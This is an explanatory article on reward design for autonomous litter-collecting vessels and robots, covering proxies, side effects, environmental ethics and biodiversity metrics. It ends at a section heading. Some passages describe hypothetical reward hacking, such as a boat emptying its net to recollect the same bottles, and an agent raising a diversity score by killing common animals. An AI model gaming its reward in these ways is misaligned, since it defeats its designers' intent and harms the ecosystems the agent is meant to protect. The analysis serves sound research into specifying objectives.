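# Putting ecological values into reward functions for autonomous environmental cleanup agents

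## What cleanup agents are and what they are rewarded for today

A cleanup agent is a robot, vessel or control program that decides for itself how to find and remove pollution. Many work on water, gathering floating plastic from rivers, harbours and lakes. Engineers train some of them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent receives a number after it acts and gradually shifts toward behaviour that raises the total. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. People who build or fund cleanup agents usually want litter removed so that animals and plants in the water fare better. Because a reward function has to be arithmetic, somebody must decide which quantities represent that goal, how to measure them, and how to weigh them against each other.

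### A small vessel and its reward

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier built a cleanup agent on a catamaran that is 1.35 metres long and weighs about 36 kilograms (*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, 2026). A glare-suppressing camera faces the water ahead, and a detection program finds litter in the image and calculates where each piece is on the surface. The boat then drives over that spot, and a net between its two hulls catches whatever floats there.

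The agent, strictly, is the program that steers. At each step it receives a state, meaning a description of the situation, which here consists of eight numbers: the last two thruster commands, the forward speed, the sideways speed, the rate of turn, the distance to the target, and the bearing of the target written as a sine and a cosine. It answers with an action, a pair of thruster commands between −1 and 1. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, in this case a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. The reward function then gives a number for that step, and the boat moves on to the next state. (The eight numbers are really observations, since the true state of the water includes a great deal that no sensor records. Batista and colleagues treat the two as the same for simplicity. For ecology the difference matters, because most of what lives under the hull is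 in the state and not in the observations.)

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … + γᵀ R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its score, and R is the reward function. The state is s and the action is a, with the step number as a subscript. E means the average over everything that chance affects, such as wind, sensor noise and the policy's own random choices. T is the last step of an episode, which is one complete run of the task. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Batista and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead for less than 0.01%. Rewards after step T don't count. Ignoring later effects is harmless when the goal is to reach a bottle, but less so when a propeller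 has cut up a reed bed, because the loss may take a season to show.

The reward at each step is a weighted sum of seven terms. The boat receives 1 for every metre it moves closer to the target, and up to 5 for turning to face the target when it starts side-on. It also receives a bonus of at most 0.01 per step when its heading is within 0.1 radian (about six degrees) of the target. It loses a small amount for thruster effort and 0.05 for every step. It loses up to 1 per step for moving backward or exceeding 0.6 metres per second. At 0.7 metres per second, this penalty is 0.63, more than twelve times the time penalty. The boat receives a one-time reward of 10 when it comes within 0.1 metres of the target.

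Suppose a target lies 6 metres away, directly to one side of the boat, and the boat reaches it head-on in 120 steps. Ignoring the discount and the terms for heading, effort and speed, the boat earns 5.9 for distance, 5 for turning and 10 for arrival, and loses 6 for time, for a total of 14.9. If it takes 200 steps, the total falls to 10.9. Circling earns nothing extra, because the penalty for moving away from the target cancels the reward for moving closer.

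The reward does not depend on what the object at the target is. The detection program identifies litter, and the steering program receives only the target's location. If the detector labelled a clump of drifting weed as a plastic bag, the boat would receive the same reward of 10 for catching it in the net.

### Proxies and what goes wrong with them

Reaching a point on the water is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designer cares about. Every reward function in this field consists of proxies, which is not a flaw in itself, since nobody can put "cleaner water" directly into a formula.

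Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. The number of objects a boat captures may be a good enough proxy for cleanliness until someone optimises for it. A boat trained to maximise that number will do best by collecting small, light, plentiful scraps, and it has no reason to tackle a drifting fishing net. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a boat could tip out its net and collect the same bottles again.

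A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for and its reward does not count. Examples include the netted weed, bycatch (living things caught or killed along with the litter), and damage to neuston, the organisms that live at the water's surface, where floating plastic also drifts. A policy can have severe side effects without any exploit or malfunction, while doing exactly what its designer asked, so they are easy to miss in a report of rising scores.

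### The HIVEX plastic task

When vessels work as a team, the reward has to cover more than one boat and one target. *HIVEX* (Siedler, 2025) provides five simulated environments for testing groups of learning agents on ecological problems. In one of them, three vessels collect plastic in a shared stretch of ocean for up to 5,000 steps. Each vessel receives its own position and heading, the position of the nearest other vessel, and a 25-by-25 grid of two-metre cells that marks floating plastic "pebbles". It can accelerate or not, and turn left, turn right or hold course.

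Siedler defines seven reward terms and switches them on or off for a main task and three sub-tasks:

| Term | Amount | Main task | Find the most polluted area | Group up | Avoid plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble collected | +1 each | yes | yes | yes | reversed (−1) |
| Lowest count among the vessels | 0.01 × that count, each step | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Border crossed | −100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
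| Collision with another vessel | −100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Closeness to another vessel | +1 or +10 each step | no | no | yes | no |
| Rise in plastic nearby | +1 per extra pebble within 25 units | no | yes | no | no |
| Contact with a pebble | −1 or −100 | no | no | no | yes |

The main task has four reward terms, counting the collision penalty, which Siedler's short summary omits but the full list applies to all four tasks. A vessel that leaves the area or hits a neighbour loses as much reward as it would gain from 100 pebbles.

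The second term matters despite its small coefficient of 0.01. It rewards every vessel for the performance of the weakest, so the fleet has a reason to help a straggler. Once the weakest vessel holds 50 pebbles, the term adds 0.5 at every step, and staying afloat for two steps is worth as much as collecting another pebble. An earlier version of the task, in Siedler's (2023) *Learning to Communicate and Collaborate in a Competitive Multi-Agent Setup*, used the same coefficient but gave the shared reward only when a vessel collected something. With vessels that could signal to one another, the shared part still averaged about 250 per episode in testing, against about 182 for the pebbles. Training responds to the totals over an episode, so a reviewer who judged the terms by their coefficients would get their importance backwards.

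Three amounts in the sub-tasks are uncertain because the written description and the equations disagree. The reward for being close to another vessel is 1 per step in the description and 10 in the equation. The penalty for touching a pebble is 1 in the description and 100 in the equation. For nearby plastic, the description gives a reward only when the count exceeds its previous maximum in the episode, while the equations compare the count with the previous step. Under the equations, a vessel could leave a dense patch and return to it for another reward. These discrepancies don't affect the main task, but a tenfold difference in the reward for closeness or a hundredfold difference in the penalty for contact would produce quite different behaviour. Only the code can settle which values were used to train the published agents. The training settings also add a curiosity bonus to the listed terms,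 rewarding situations that the learning program predicts badly, at a strength of 0.1 against 0.9 for the listed terms.

The simulated sea contains no living things, and none of the seven reward terms concerns them. Yet Siedler's 2023 paper opens with plastic's harm to animals as a reason for the work: around 800 marine and coastal species affected, and 100,000 marine mammals and a million seabirds killed each year. Using the pebble count as a proxy for that harm assumes that fewer pebbles mean less harm and that collecting them does no harm itself.

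### Rewards for swarms and fleets

The 2023 work of Shrudhi, Mohanty and Elias, *Control and Coordination of a Swarm of Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, is of mostly historical interest now, but its formula is a clear specimen of the weighted sum:

R = w₁ R_collect − w₂ P_coll − w₃ P_time + w₄ R_coord

R_collect rewards collecting trash, P_coll penalizes hitting another robot or an obstacle, P_time penalizes each step, and R_coord rewards the robots for staying near one another. The w's are weights, and Shrudhi and colleagues give no values for them, so the formula doesn't specify how much trash offsets a collision. The coordination term is the sum of 1 − D over all pairs of robots, where D is the distance between the two. If D runs from 0 to 1 and the term applies at every step, four vessels side by side form six pairs and receive nearly 6w₄ per step without collecting anything. Whether that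 exceeds the reward for trash depends on the missing weights.

Later fleet designs penalize crowding instead. In *Multiobjective Environmental Cleanup with Autonomous Surface Vehicle Fleets* (2025), a fleet of autonomous surface vehicles (ASVs) first explores to locate trash and then switches to collecting it, in simulations of the port of Málaga and the smaller Alamillo Lake. A shared neural network has a separate output for each phase, and the length of the exploration phase sets the balance between exploring and collecting. The fullest description of the reward is in a 2026 follow-up, *Adaptive Policy Switching for Multi-Agent ASVs in Multi-Objective Aquatic Cleaning Environments*, by Seck, Yanes-Luis and colleagues. They write that they kept the reward from their previous fixed-phase study, and their description of that study closely matches the 2025 paper.

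Each vehicle in this design receives two rewards at every step. The exploration reward gives credit for each newly seen cell of the map, split among the vehicles that see it at the same time. It subtracts a penalty that grows with every consecutive step without a discovery, and another for looking where the fleet has looked recently. The cleaning reward gives 1 for each item collected, plus bonuses for being near known trash and for sightings that raise the trash count on the shared map, and subtracts 1 per step as a time penalty. Collecting one item per step offsets that penalty, and the bonuses guide the vehicle between pickups.

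Neither reward includes energy or collisions, but the program limits both. Each vehicle has a budget of 200 movement units per episode, using 1 for a straight step and about 1.41 for a diagonal one, and its episode ends when the budget runs out. The program blocks any move into an obstacle before the vehicle can choose it, and a separate procedure resolves conflicts when two vehicles head for the same cell. A factor missing from a reward function can therefore still be handled by a limit. In principle, a designer could protect wildlife the same way, by marking a nesting bank as non-navigable to keep every vehicle off it. The maps that Seck and colleagues use mark only obstacles.

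Their measures of success are the percentage of the map visited and the percentage of trash removed. A policy that removed the lake's water lilies would score as well on both measures as one that left them alone.

Other groups divide the work between types of vehicle. In *Optimizing Plastic Waste Collection in Water Bodies Using Heterogeneous Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues (2024) trained a team of scouts to keep a map of the contamination up to date and a team of cleaners to collect the waste. Such fleets learn from a map of waste, so their policies cannot distinguish a barren corner of a harbour from a seagrass meadow.

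### Where the living things are missing

Side by side, the four designs with published terms look like this. Entries in brackets are limits that operate outside the reward.

| Design | Litter | Time | Energy | Collisions | Living things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVEX main task (Siedler) | +1 per pebble; 0.01 × lowest count | none | none | −100 for a vessel or the border | none |
| Swarm, 2023 (Shrudhi and colleagues) | weighted reward per collection | weighted penalty | none | weighted penalty | none |
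| Fleet, 2025–26 (Seck and colleagues) | +1 per item; nearness; map updates | −1 per step while cleaning | none (movement budget) | none (blocked moves) | none |
| Floating-waste vessel, 2026 (Batista and colleagues) | progress; heading; +10 on arrival | −0.05 per step | small charge for thrust | none | none |

The last column is empty for all four designs. None of them includes harm to living things in its reward or sets a limit on that harm instead. Four designs are a small sample, and a cleanup reward with an ecological term may well exist elsewhere. Still, these four come from separate groups, use different algorithms and vessels, and differ on nearly everything else, including whether to penalize time, whether to penalize energy use or cap it, and whether to reward or penalize closeness between vessels.

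Leaving a term out of a reward function gives it a weight of zero. Suppose one route yields 100 pebbles and passes through a dense raft of surface life, while another yields 99 through empty water. Under the HIVEX main task, all else being equal, the first route is better by one pebble, however much life the raft holds. Ordinary successful training is enough to teach an agent to prefer that route, even if it finds no clever exploit.

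Batista and colleagues were studying whether a controller trained in simulation would still steer properly on a real pond, and Siedler was building a test of cooperation. Neither set out to specify every requirement for a working cleanup service, and protection for wildlife might belong in another part of the system, such as the detector, the net or the operator's permit. Leaving wildlife out of the reward is reasonable when the learned program only steers to the next point, but less so as it takes over more of the decisions. A fleet policy chooses where to search, how often to return and which patches to work first, and those choices largely determine which organisms the vessels encounter.

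HIVEX itself contains something closer to an ecological term, though in a planting task. Siedler's reforestation drones earn up to 20 for each seed they drop, depending on its distance from the nearest existing tree. This reward falls linearly from 20 at 2.5 units to 0 at 75, so a seed that lands 10 units from a tree earns about 17.9. A seed that lands closer than 2.5 units to a tree or another new seed earns nothing. A successful drop also earns up to 10 for distance from the drone station. The location reward is a crude proxy for fertile ground because it ignores species, so the drones would earn as much for a single-species plantation as for a mixed wood.

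The design does show that filling the missing column is technically possible. The simulator hides the map of good planting ground from the drones and uses it only to calculate the reward. A simulated sea could include a hidden map of neuston or seabirds in the same way, and the reward could penalize vessels for what they disturb. Someone would first have to decide what goes on the map and how much to penalize each disturbance.

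### Machines already at work

Most cleanup machines in service instead rely on people and equipment for ecological safeguards. Many are barely agents. Maritime Professional's *Clean Up Vessels are Smarter than Fishing for Trash* describes RanMarine boats that are driven from on board, controlled remotely from shore, or navigate autonomously, using laser ranging to avoid collisions. In the first two cases, a person decides what to collect and can steer around ducks without a reward function that accounts for them.

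SeaClear2.0, a more ambitious project with European Union funding, combines drones with surface and underwater robots to find litter on the seabed and lift it out. The European Commission's *Robot clean-up crews tackle litter on Europe's seabed* presents the fleets as a replacement for dangerous and dirty work. In September 2025 the project demonstrated an underwater claw with four fingers in Marseille. Noticias Ambientales' *SeaClear2.0* reports that the claw can press with up to 4,000 newtons and handle objects of up to 250 kilograms. The controller adjusts the force to avoid breaking fragile material, and software builds a three-dimensional model of the object to find the safest grip, partly to avoid shedding microplastics. According to EarthSky, the project ends in late 2026 and aims to have local authorities across Europe use the system.

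SeaClear2.0 takes much of its approach from an earlier project, SeaClear, which worked in Hamburg and Dubrovnik. *Robots detect and collect litter in marine environments*, published by the EU's research information service, CORDIS, describes three ecological precautions in that earlier project. The basket that receives the litter is designed to protect marine life. The developers trained the recognition software not to mistake organisms for litter. Some litter should also stay where it is, because an object such as a cinder block can become a rich habitat on the seabed. This third precaution conflicts with a reward of +1 per item, which assumes that removing any piece of litter is good. Removing a block that has become a habitat should earn a negative reward, but the robot can't determine this by identifying the block alone, because its value depends on what has settled on it.

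The earlier project aimed for an 80% success rate in identifying litter and 90% in collecting it. If the two rates multiply, about 72% of the litter would be collected. Neither target limits how many living things the gripper may pick up by mistake. SeaClear2.0 has since planned a database that would sort litter by properties such as size, material, weight, solidity and location, according to CORDIS's list of project results. A field recording whether organisms live in or on the litter would be a useful addition.

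The Ocean Cleanup, a Dutch non-profit, works on a far larger scale. Its System 03, which began operating in the Great Pacific Garbage Patch in 2023, is a floating barrier about 2.2 kilometres long. Two crewed ships tow it slowly in a U shape, so that plastic drifts into a collecting bag at the closed end. People choose the course with help from models of where plastic gathers. Observers and cameras monitor for animals, and the bag has a hatch that lets trapped animals escape. Siedler names the organisation's fleet as one inspiration for the simulated plastic task, which includes the collecting but not the observers, cameras or hatch.

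## Deciding which ecological values the agent should serve

The escape hatch in System 03 gives a trapped turtle a way out, but crabs and barnacles on a plastic crate in the same bag go up on deck with the crate. The design reflects a judgement about which living things count, whether or not anyone argued it through, and a reward function has to state that judgement more exactly. Environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with what people owe to the natural world, offers at least five views of what counts. People who hold any of them would probably agree that plastic doesn't belong in the sea, so a designer can be well into the work before noticing that the views lead to different designs.

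### Five answers and the objectives they lead to

Defenders of animals argue that moral concern should depend on the capacity to suffer, which many animals have, rather than on the ability to reason or speak. Infants can do neither, yet hardly anyone thinks it acceptable to use them in painful experiments. J. Baird Callicott sets out this argument in *Animal Liberation* (1980) to contrast it with a different view of nature. How many animals the argument covers depends on the evidence for sentience, the ability to have conscious experiences. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) reports general agreement that all mammals and birds are sentient, and strong evidence for reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods such as octopuses. Recent research suggests that crabs and their relatives are sentient too.

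Conservationists can act on concern for animal welfare in a mild or a radical way. Sandler and Palmer describe "compassionate conservation" as treating welfare as a limit on how conservationists pursue their goals, much as consent limits how a doctor pursues a patient's health. A cleanup agent that followed this approach would collect litter in whatever way hurts the fewest animals. The newer wild animal welfare movement makes reducing suffering the goal itself, including suffering caused by hunger and predators. Neither approach gives plants or rarity any weight of their own, so one of the last fifty turtles of a species counts the same as one of fifty thousand.

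The American philosopher Paul Taylor extended moral standing much further. Taylor (1981), in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, defended a "life-centered" ethics in which every organism, even a barnacle, has a good of its own that it pursues, whether or not it feels anything. Species and ecosystems have no standing of their own in this view because, as the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature"* put it, only individuals are alive. An agent with this objective would have to minimise the number of organisms it kills, which quickly becomes unmanageable because a litre of seawater holds something like a billion bacteria. Critics objected early on that Taylor's outlook makes killing a wildflower as bad as killing a person, and Taylor replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). The theory includes a system of rules for conduct, so a designer who shares it would do better to write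 rules about what the vessel may not destroy than to add up deaths. Even then, the objective would not distinguish a common weed from the last stand of a rare one.

Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, judged actions by whether they protect "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", meaning the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place taken together. The best reason for this view is that an ethics of individuals has trouble explaining why the things environmentalists most want to prevent are bad. For example, no particular individual suffers when a hillside erodes. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, working in the same tradition, argued that extinction is a loss beyond the deaths of a species' last members because it ends a whole line of descent. Leopold hunted all his life, which Callicott considers consistent with the land ethic. In 1998, answering criticism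 from Dale Jamieson, Callicott withdrew many of his 1980 conclusions but kept the basic distinction between concern for wholes and concern for individuals.

An agent with Leopold's objective would try to preserve native species and keep their habitats functioning. It would lose almost no reward for drowning 200 gulls from a colony of 40,000, because the colony would recover.

Other writers value wild places because they run themselves, which gives a wood or a reef a kind of autonomy. *Ecocentrism in Insufficient* (2023) compares intervening for such a place's benefit with interfering in other people's lives for their own good, which may be wrong even when it helps. The matching objective for a cleanup agent is to remove what people have put in and otherwise disturb the place as little as possible. Eric Katz, a longstanding critic of ecological restoration, thinks even this is self-defeating,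 because managing a place toward wildness imposes another human purpose on it. *Herding Katz* replies that wildness can mean an unbroken history, which a felled forest has lost for good, or freedom from human control, which can still increase. That seems right for litter, since lifting a net off a reef doesn't restore its unbroken history but does leave the reef more to itself.

This objective doesn't account for ecological outcomes, so the agent loses no reward if a reef collapses without further human intervention. *Response to the letter regarding "Guardians and gardeners"*, part of a 2026 dispute over American wilderness policy, makes the opposing case that management philosophies that predate rapid climate change may now limit people's ability to protect natural conditions.

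The agent could also serve benefits to people, which are mostly what a harbour authority pays for. Sandler and Palmer cite an argument for this objective, that a broad and long-term view of human interests leads to policies that are good for nature too. People can also complain when the objective is wrong, which other species cannot do. But an agent that maximised these benefits would clean the beaches with the most visitors and ignore the neuston of the open ocean unless someone's catch depended on it. The Daily Maverick opinion piece *When science overreaches* (2026) objects that ecologists who present usefulness to people as the pragmatic starting point are taking a contested ethical position without defending it.

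### A drifting net with animals living on it

Biologists have found coastal animals, including anemones and small crustaceans, living and breeding on plastic in the open North Pacific. The litter is habitat for these animals, as the cinder block on the seabed was for the animals that SeaClear's developers wanted to leave undisturbed.

In a hypothetical case, a lost fishing net weighs 40 kilograms and carries 60 small crabs and 3,000 barnacles, all of coastal species that would not otherwise live so far out. Hauling the net aboard kills them all. Left in the water, the net would drown two turtles on average before it sank. If each death counts as −1 and each death prevented as +1, hauling in the net scores −3,058.

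| What counts | Score for removing the net | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient animals, crabs excluded | +2 | remove |
| Sentient animals, crabs included | 2 − 60 = −58 | leave |
| Every living thing (these animals only) | 2 − 3,060 = −3,058 | leave |
| Species and ecosystems | no score per death; fewer threats to turtles and fewer species out of place | remove |
| Autonomy of wild processes | a human object gone, and a community that assembled itself gone with it | unclear |
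| Benefits to people | 40 kg less gear to foul propellers | remove |

Even within a single ethical position, the decision reverses depending on whether crabs feel anything, which is an empirical question. It can also reverse depending on how much a turtle's death matters compared with a crab's. The benefits and harms of removal are equal if one turtle counts for 30 crabs. Most defenders of animals could accept a ratio of this kind because they share the principle of equal consideration of similar interests, and a turtle may have more at stake in staying alive. Taylor's principle of equal worth makes such a ratio much harder to justify.

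Leopold's followers get a clear answer only because, in this example, the rafting species are foreign to the open ocean and the turtles are worth worrying about. If a threatened native species were living on the net, the answer could change. A reward of +1 per item, or per kilogram, favours removal in all of these cases without anyone having considered them.

### Robots that kill starfish for the sake of a reef

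COTSbot is an underwater robot that Matthew Dunbabin developed at Queensland University of Technology to protect the Great Barrier Reef. It looks for crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and injects them with a lethal dose. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) reports that it carries 200 doses and navigates and recognises its targets on its own. For the first trial on living starfish, the university planned to have a person confirm each identification before the injection. RangerBot, from the same university, followed in 2018, with a stated detection accuracy of more than 99%.

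Even with accuracy like that, a robot can inject many wrong objects when starfish are scarce. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time, both about starfish and about everything else, and the robot examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are starfish. It would correctly identify 99 starfish but also mistake 99 of the other 9,900 objects for starfish, so half of its 198 injections would go into the wrong thing. On a reef in the middle of an outbreak, a much larger share of the injections would go into starfish. The accuracy needed therefore depends on how common the starfish are, and the person's confirmation is most useful when they are scarce.

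Even a perfect detector would not settle whether the agent should kill the starfish. Starfish aren't among the animals for which Sandler and Palmer report strong evidence of sentience, so an objective based on suffering might not penalise the injections, and reef fish would gain habitat. But some advocates believe that most wild animals have bad lives. If so, a healthier reef with more fish contains more suffering. Sandler and Palmer argue that if wild lives are that bad and nobody can improve them, fewer wild animals would be better, and the massive loss of vertebrates over the past 50 years starts to look like a good thing. They present this as an absurd result that counts against the position. It is also a practical warning for designers, because an agent told to minimise total suffering would score best on a reef with no animals.

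Taylor's ethics can support arguments both for and against the robot. A rule against killing organisms would forbid it from killing starfish, but a count of deaths might favour it, because corals are also alive and one starfish can destroy a great many coral polyps.

The robot is easiest to justify as protection for the reef as a whole, but even that justification limits how many starfish it should kill. In Yong's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *The Atlantic*, the ecologist Erle Ellis points out that the crown-of-thorns starfish is a native species that goes through occasional outbreaks. He finds automatically killing many animals in the name of protecting nature "a little disturbing". Because the starfish is native, an agent that protects the reef community should reduce it to ordinary numbers and then stop. An agent rewarded +1 per starfish would continue after the outbreak had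 ended. The same ethics sets no minimum population for lionfish in the Atlantic, the target of a similar project, because they are an introduced species there.

For those who care about autonomy, whether the robot is meddling depends on why outbreaks happen. It is meddling if they are part of how the reef works. Some reef scientists think that nutrients running off farmland feed the starfish larvae. In that case, the robot offsets a human influence, though cutting the run-off would do that more directly.

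Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017), in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, classify COTSbot as an "ecobot", a robot that performs an ecological function, in this case a predator's. They distinguish ecobots from robots that only help researchers observe, and they include removing contaminants among an ecobot's possible jobs, so many cleanup agents belong in this class. Their most useful question for a reward designer is whether an ecosystem might come to rely on the robot. If it did, removing the robot could weaken the ecosystem, and the robot's users might be obliged to maintain the ecosystem indefinitely. An ordinary reward function doesn't account for this dependence. A robot that kept starfish numbers down for five years and then broke down could still earn a perfect score, because the starfish would rebound after the episode's last step.

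Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser do not favour any ethical theory. They call for an analysis that covers a robot's whole life, from design to disposal, and weighs human-centred goods against ecosystem-centred ones. The follow-up paper, *Steps Toward an Ethics of Environmental Robotics* (Donhauser, van Wynsberghe and Bearden, 2020), turns the classification into a list of questions and adds the concern that people, too, may come to depend on such machines.

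### Leaving the choice to the machine

Given this much disagreement, a designer might hope that a capable enough system could work out for itself what a wild place needs. *Designing Autonomy* (Cantrell, Martin and Ellis, 2017) explores that hope in a thought experiment. Its "wildness creator", an extreme form of cleanup agent, is a deep-learning system with physical equipment that can sense and alter a site. It strengthens nonhuman influences and counters every human one. According to the summary of its operating principles in Zona-M's *Automatic Wildness Creators* (2020), it cancels noise, blocks artificial light and removes litter and pollutants, using methods that it learns for itself and that people eventually can't understand.

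According to Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy*, Galaz and Mouazen (2017) objected in *"New Wilderness" Requires Algorithmic Transparency* that conservation biology supplies good arguments for many goals, such as saving rare species, keeping common ones abundant or preserving a particular community, and that choosing one is a decision about values. The same commentary raises the question of whether the system could cull a species that was becoming dominant. Labrou and Montsenigos (2023), in *In the Garden of Anthropos*, add the question of who would be responsible for halting the system if it went wrong, given that nobody could see how it reached its decisions.

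The team behind the proposal replied in a one-page letter, *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness* (2017). In Yong's article, they openly say they have little desire to build what they proposed. Cantrell says that it isn't the direction they should be going, and calls the paper partly tongue-in-cheek. Martin says that people present decisions about which species get to live in a landscape as technical when they are "very social and political".

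The objection about goals seems decisive. A learning system can discover strategies that no human would have thought of, but something has to score them, and scoring them by how well they "counter all human influence" already puts one value, autonomy, above the other four. Under that goal, the system would dismantle a nesting platform that people had put up for an endangered bird.

### Who gets to choose

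If people have to choose the values, it matters which people do. Chapman and colleagues argue that much of the choice happens before anyone writes a reward. For example, the designer of a program that sets fishing quotas may describe the sea only by the size of the fish stock, or may include the surrounding ecosystem. The designer may also let the program set only an annual quota, or let it close areas of sea for a time. These choices change the program's decisions and, once somebody acts on them, the sea itself. Chapman and colleagues call this power "world-making". Designers of the fleets that learn from a map of waste have it too. If the state doesn't include birds and the agents can't wait until the nesting season ends, a reward for protecting birds would do little to protect them.

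The people who define the agent's problem may work far from the water it cleans. *Conservation by algorithm* warns that knowledge ends up in databases controlled by analysts and programmers who may never have seen the place. These people can also be hard to hold responsible. A negligence claim generally requires that the harm was foreseeable, and Chapman and colleagues point out that a developer could blame the environment in which the agent learned. They propose consulting the communities that depend on the resource, keeping data and code open, and settling legal responsibility in advance. Their argument is conceptual and rests on hypothetical cases, since most uses of reinforcement learning in environmental policy were still proposals when they wrote. Still, it takes little evidence to show that whoever defines the problem influences the result.

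Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support "human and ecological flourishing" and want users and communities to decide what those systems optimise. Fish and seagrass can't take part in that decision, so somebody has to represent them, and a representative from an animal welfare group will ask for different things from one who works on endangered species. Consultation can make the choice legitimate even if the five positions still conflict.

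### Writing the objectives down

A group can start as decision analysts do, by asking why each proposed objective matters, in order to separate ends from means. It might want to collect more litter so that fewer birds get tangled in it, and want that because the birds suffer or because the colony is shrinking. The group has reached an end when the only answer left is that the objective matters in itself. Preventing suffering and sustaining the colony are different ends, one about individuals and one about a population, and a group that stops at "protect birds" won't find out if its members disagree about which they want.

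The results form a hierarchy, with ends at the top and the means to each underneath. An invented harbour with a seagrass bed might end up with this:

| End | Role | Means | Chosen by | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seagrass bed and its native species persist | goal | remove litter that smothers the bed; keep propellers off it | harbour authority, advised by ecologists | species that live on the litter |
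| The vessels cause no serious suffering to sentient animals | limit | low speed; closed areas in the nesting season | authority and an animal welfare group | suffering from predators, cold and disease |
| People can swim and moor safely | goal | collect at beaches and slipways | residents and boat owners at two public meetings | people who use the harbour but missed the meetings |

Kilograms collected is a means, so it is not listed among the ends. Removing an old brick with seagrass growing round it serves none of those ends, so the vessel has no reason to do it. Keeping means out of the top level also prevents double counting. Suppose removing ten kilograms of litter is worth 5 points to the harbour, entirely because of the birds it saves. If the reward gives 5 points for the litter and another 5 for the birds, the agent receives 10 points for a benefit worth 5, and will accept twice as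 much damage elsewhere to get it.

The roles column draws on the distinction between compassionate conservation and the wild animal welfare movement. Treating suffering as a limit means that the vessels must not cause it, but they need not stop herons from hunting. A different group could reasonably make reducing suffering a goal, but it would then have to say how much seagrass it would give up to do so.

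People who object to a choice can raise it with those named in the fourth column. The last column probably does more for accountability, because a designer who has written "species that live on the litter" there can't easily claim later that their deaths were unforeseeable. It also gives a marine biologist who reads the record before launch something specific to dispute. In the same document, the group should decide what happens when two goals conflict, for instance when the litter that endangers swimmers lies in the middle of the seagrass. Otherwise, whoever sets the numbers in the reward will decide for them.

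## Choosing a number to stand for biodiversity

The first goal in the harbour's record was that the seagrass bed and its native species persist. The reward needs a number that rises and falls with the condition of the bed. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2026) cites a compendium of more than 570 biodiversity metrics. Ecologists designed most of these to describe places, but an agent that maximises one may raise it in ways a surveyor would never think of, some of which involve killing animals.

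### Counting species and weighing the common ones

Species richness, S, is the number of species present. It is easy to explain and very widely used. Fletcher, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, found the term in 19,174 policy documents from 1985 to 2023. They consider it a poor measure for many conservation problems, partly because one individual of a new species raises richness, but richness falls only when every individual of a species is gone. An agent rewarded for richness could kill 69 of 70 crabs without losing any reward. Recorded richness also rises the longer people search. If an agent received +1 for each species on its own list, it might get more reward from surveying than from cleaning.

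Other measures take account of how common each species is. Let pᵢ be the share of all individuals that belong to species i. The Shannon index is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and expresses how uncertain one would be about the species of an individual picked at random. The Simpson index is

λ = Σ pᵢ²

which is the probability that two random picks belong to the same species. A high λ means low diversity, so people often report 1 − λ instead. That version makes a bad reward. With 200 equally common species it equals 0.995, and with 100 it equals 0.99, so an agent that wiped out half the species would lose about half a percent of its score.

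Hill numbers, which the British ecologist Mark Hill described in 1973, avoid this problem by putting all three measures on one scale:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The result is an effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. A higher order q gives common species more weight. At q = 0 every species counts the same, and D₀ is richness. At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its limit is e^H, the exponential of the Shannon index. At q = 2 it is 1/λ, and rare species barely affect it. Losing half of 200 equally common species now correctly halves the score at every order.

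### An agent that gains by killing

Suppose a patch of seabed has 100 animals of five species, numbering 70, 15, 10, 4 and 1. The squared shares are 0.49, 0.0225, 0.01, 0.0016 and 0.0001. They sum to 0.5242, so D₂ is 1/0.5242, or about 1.91. By this measure, the patch is slightly less diverse than one with two equally common species.

A robot then drags a net off the bottom and kills 30 animals of the most common species. The five species now have 40, 15, 10, 4 and 1 animals. Their squared shares add up to about 0.396, so D₂ rises to 2.52. No species has gained any animals, but an agent rewarded for increasing D₂ would receive about 0.6 for killing the 30.

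The same problem can arise in any uneven community. Removing an individual of species i raises D₂ whenever pᵢ is greater than λ (very nearly, since individuals come in whole numbers), and the most common species in an uneven community meets that condition. In the example, if the robot killed only members of the most common species, its score would peak at 3.63, with 11 of the original 70 left. If it could kill the others too, it would score highest by leaving one animal of each species. Five of the 100 animals would remain, and D₂ would be 5, the maximum for five species.

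Adding species can also raise the score. A vessel that moves between harbours can carry animals on its hull. If it leaves behind one individual each of three foreign species, richness rises from 5 to 8 and D₂ rises slightly, from 1.91 to 2.02. This could happen through ordinary travel between ports, without anyone planning it.

Switching to another order doesn't solve the problem, because a Hill number of any order doesn't reflect how many animals there are in total or which species they belong to. Fletcher and colleagues show how leaving out species identity can matter. They reanalysed 33 years of bird counts from abandoned farmland in north-east England, where the aim was to restore woodland. Woodland birds increased in both species and numbers, yet total richness fell because farmland birds disappeared. The Hill number based on the Shannon index also fell. The one based on the Simpson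 index rose slightly, but only because it gives more weight to common species.

### Adding similarity and a reference community

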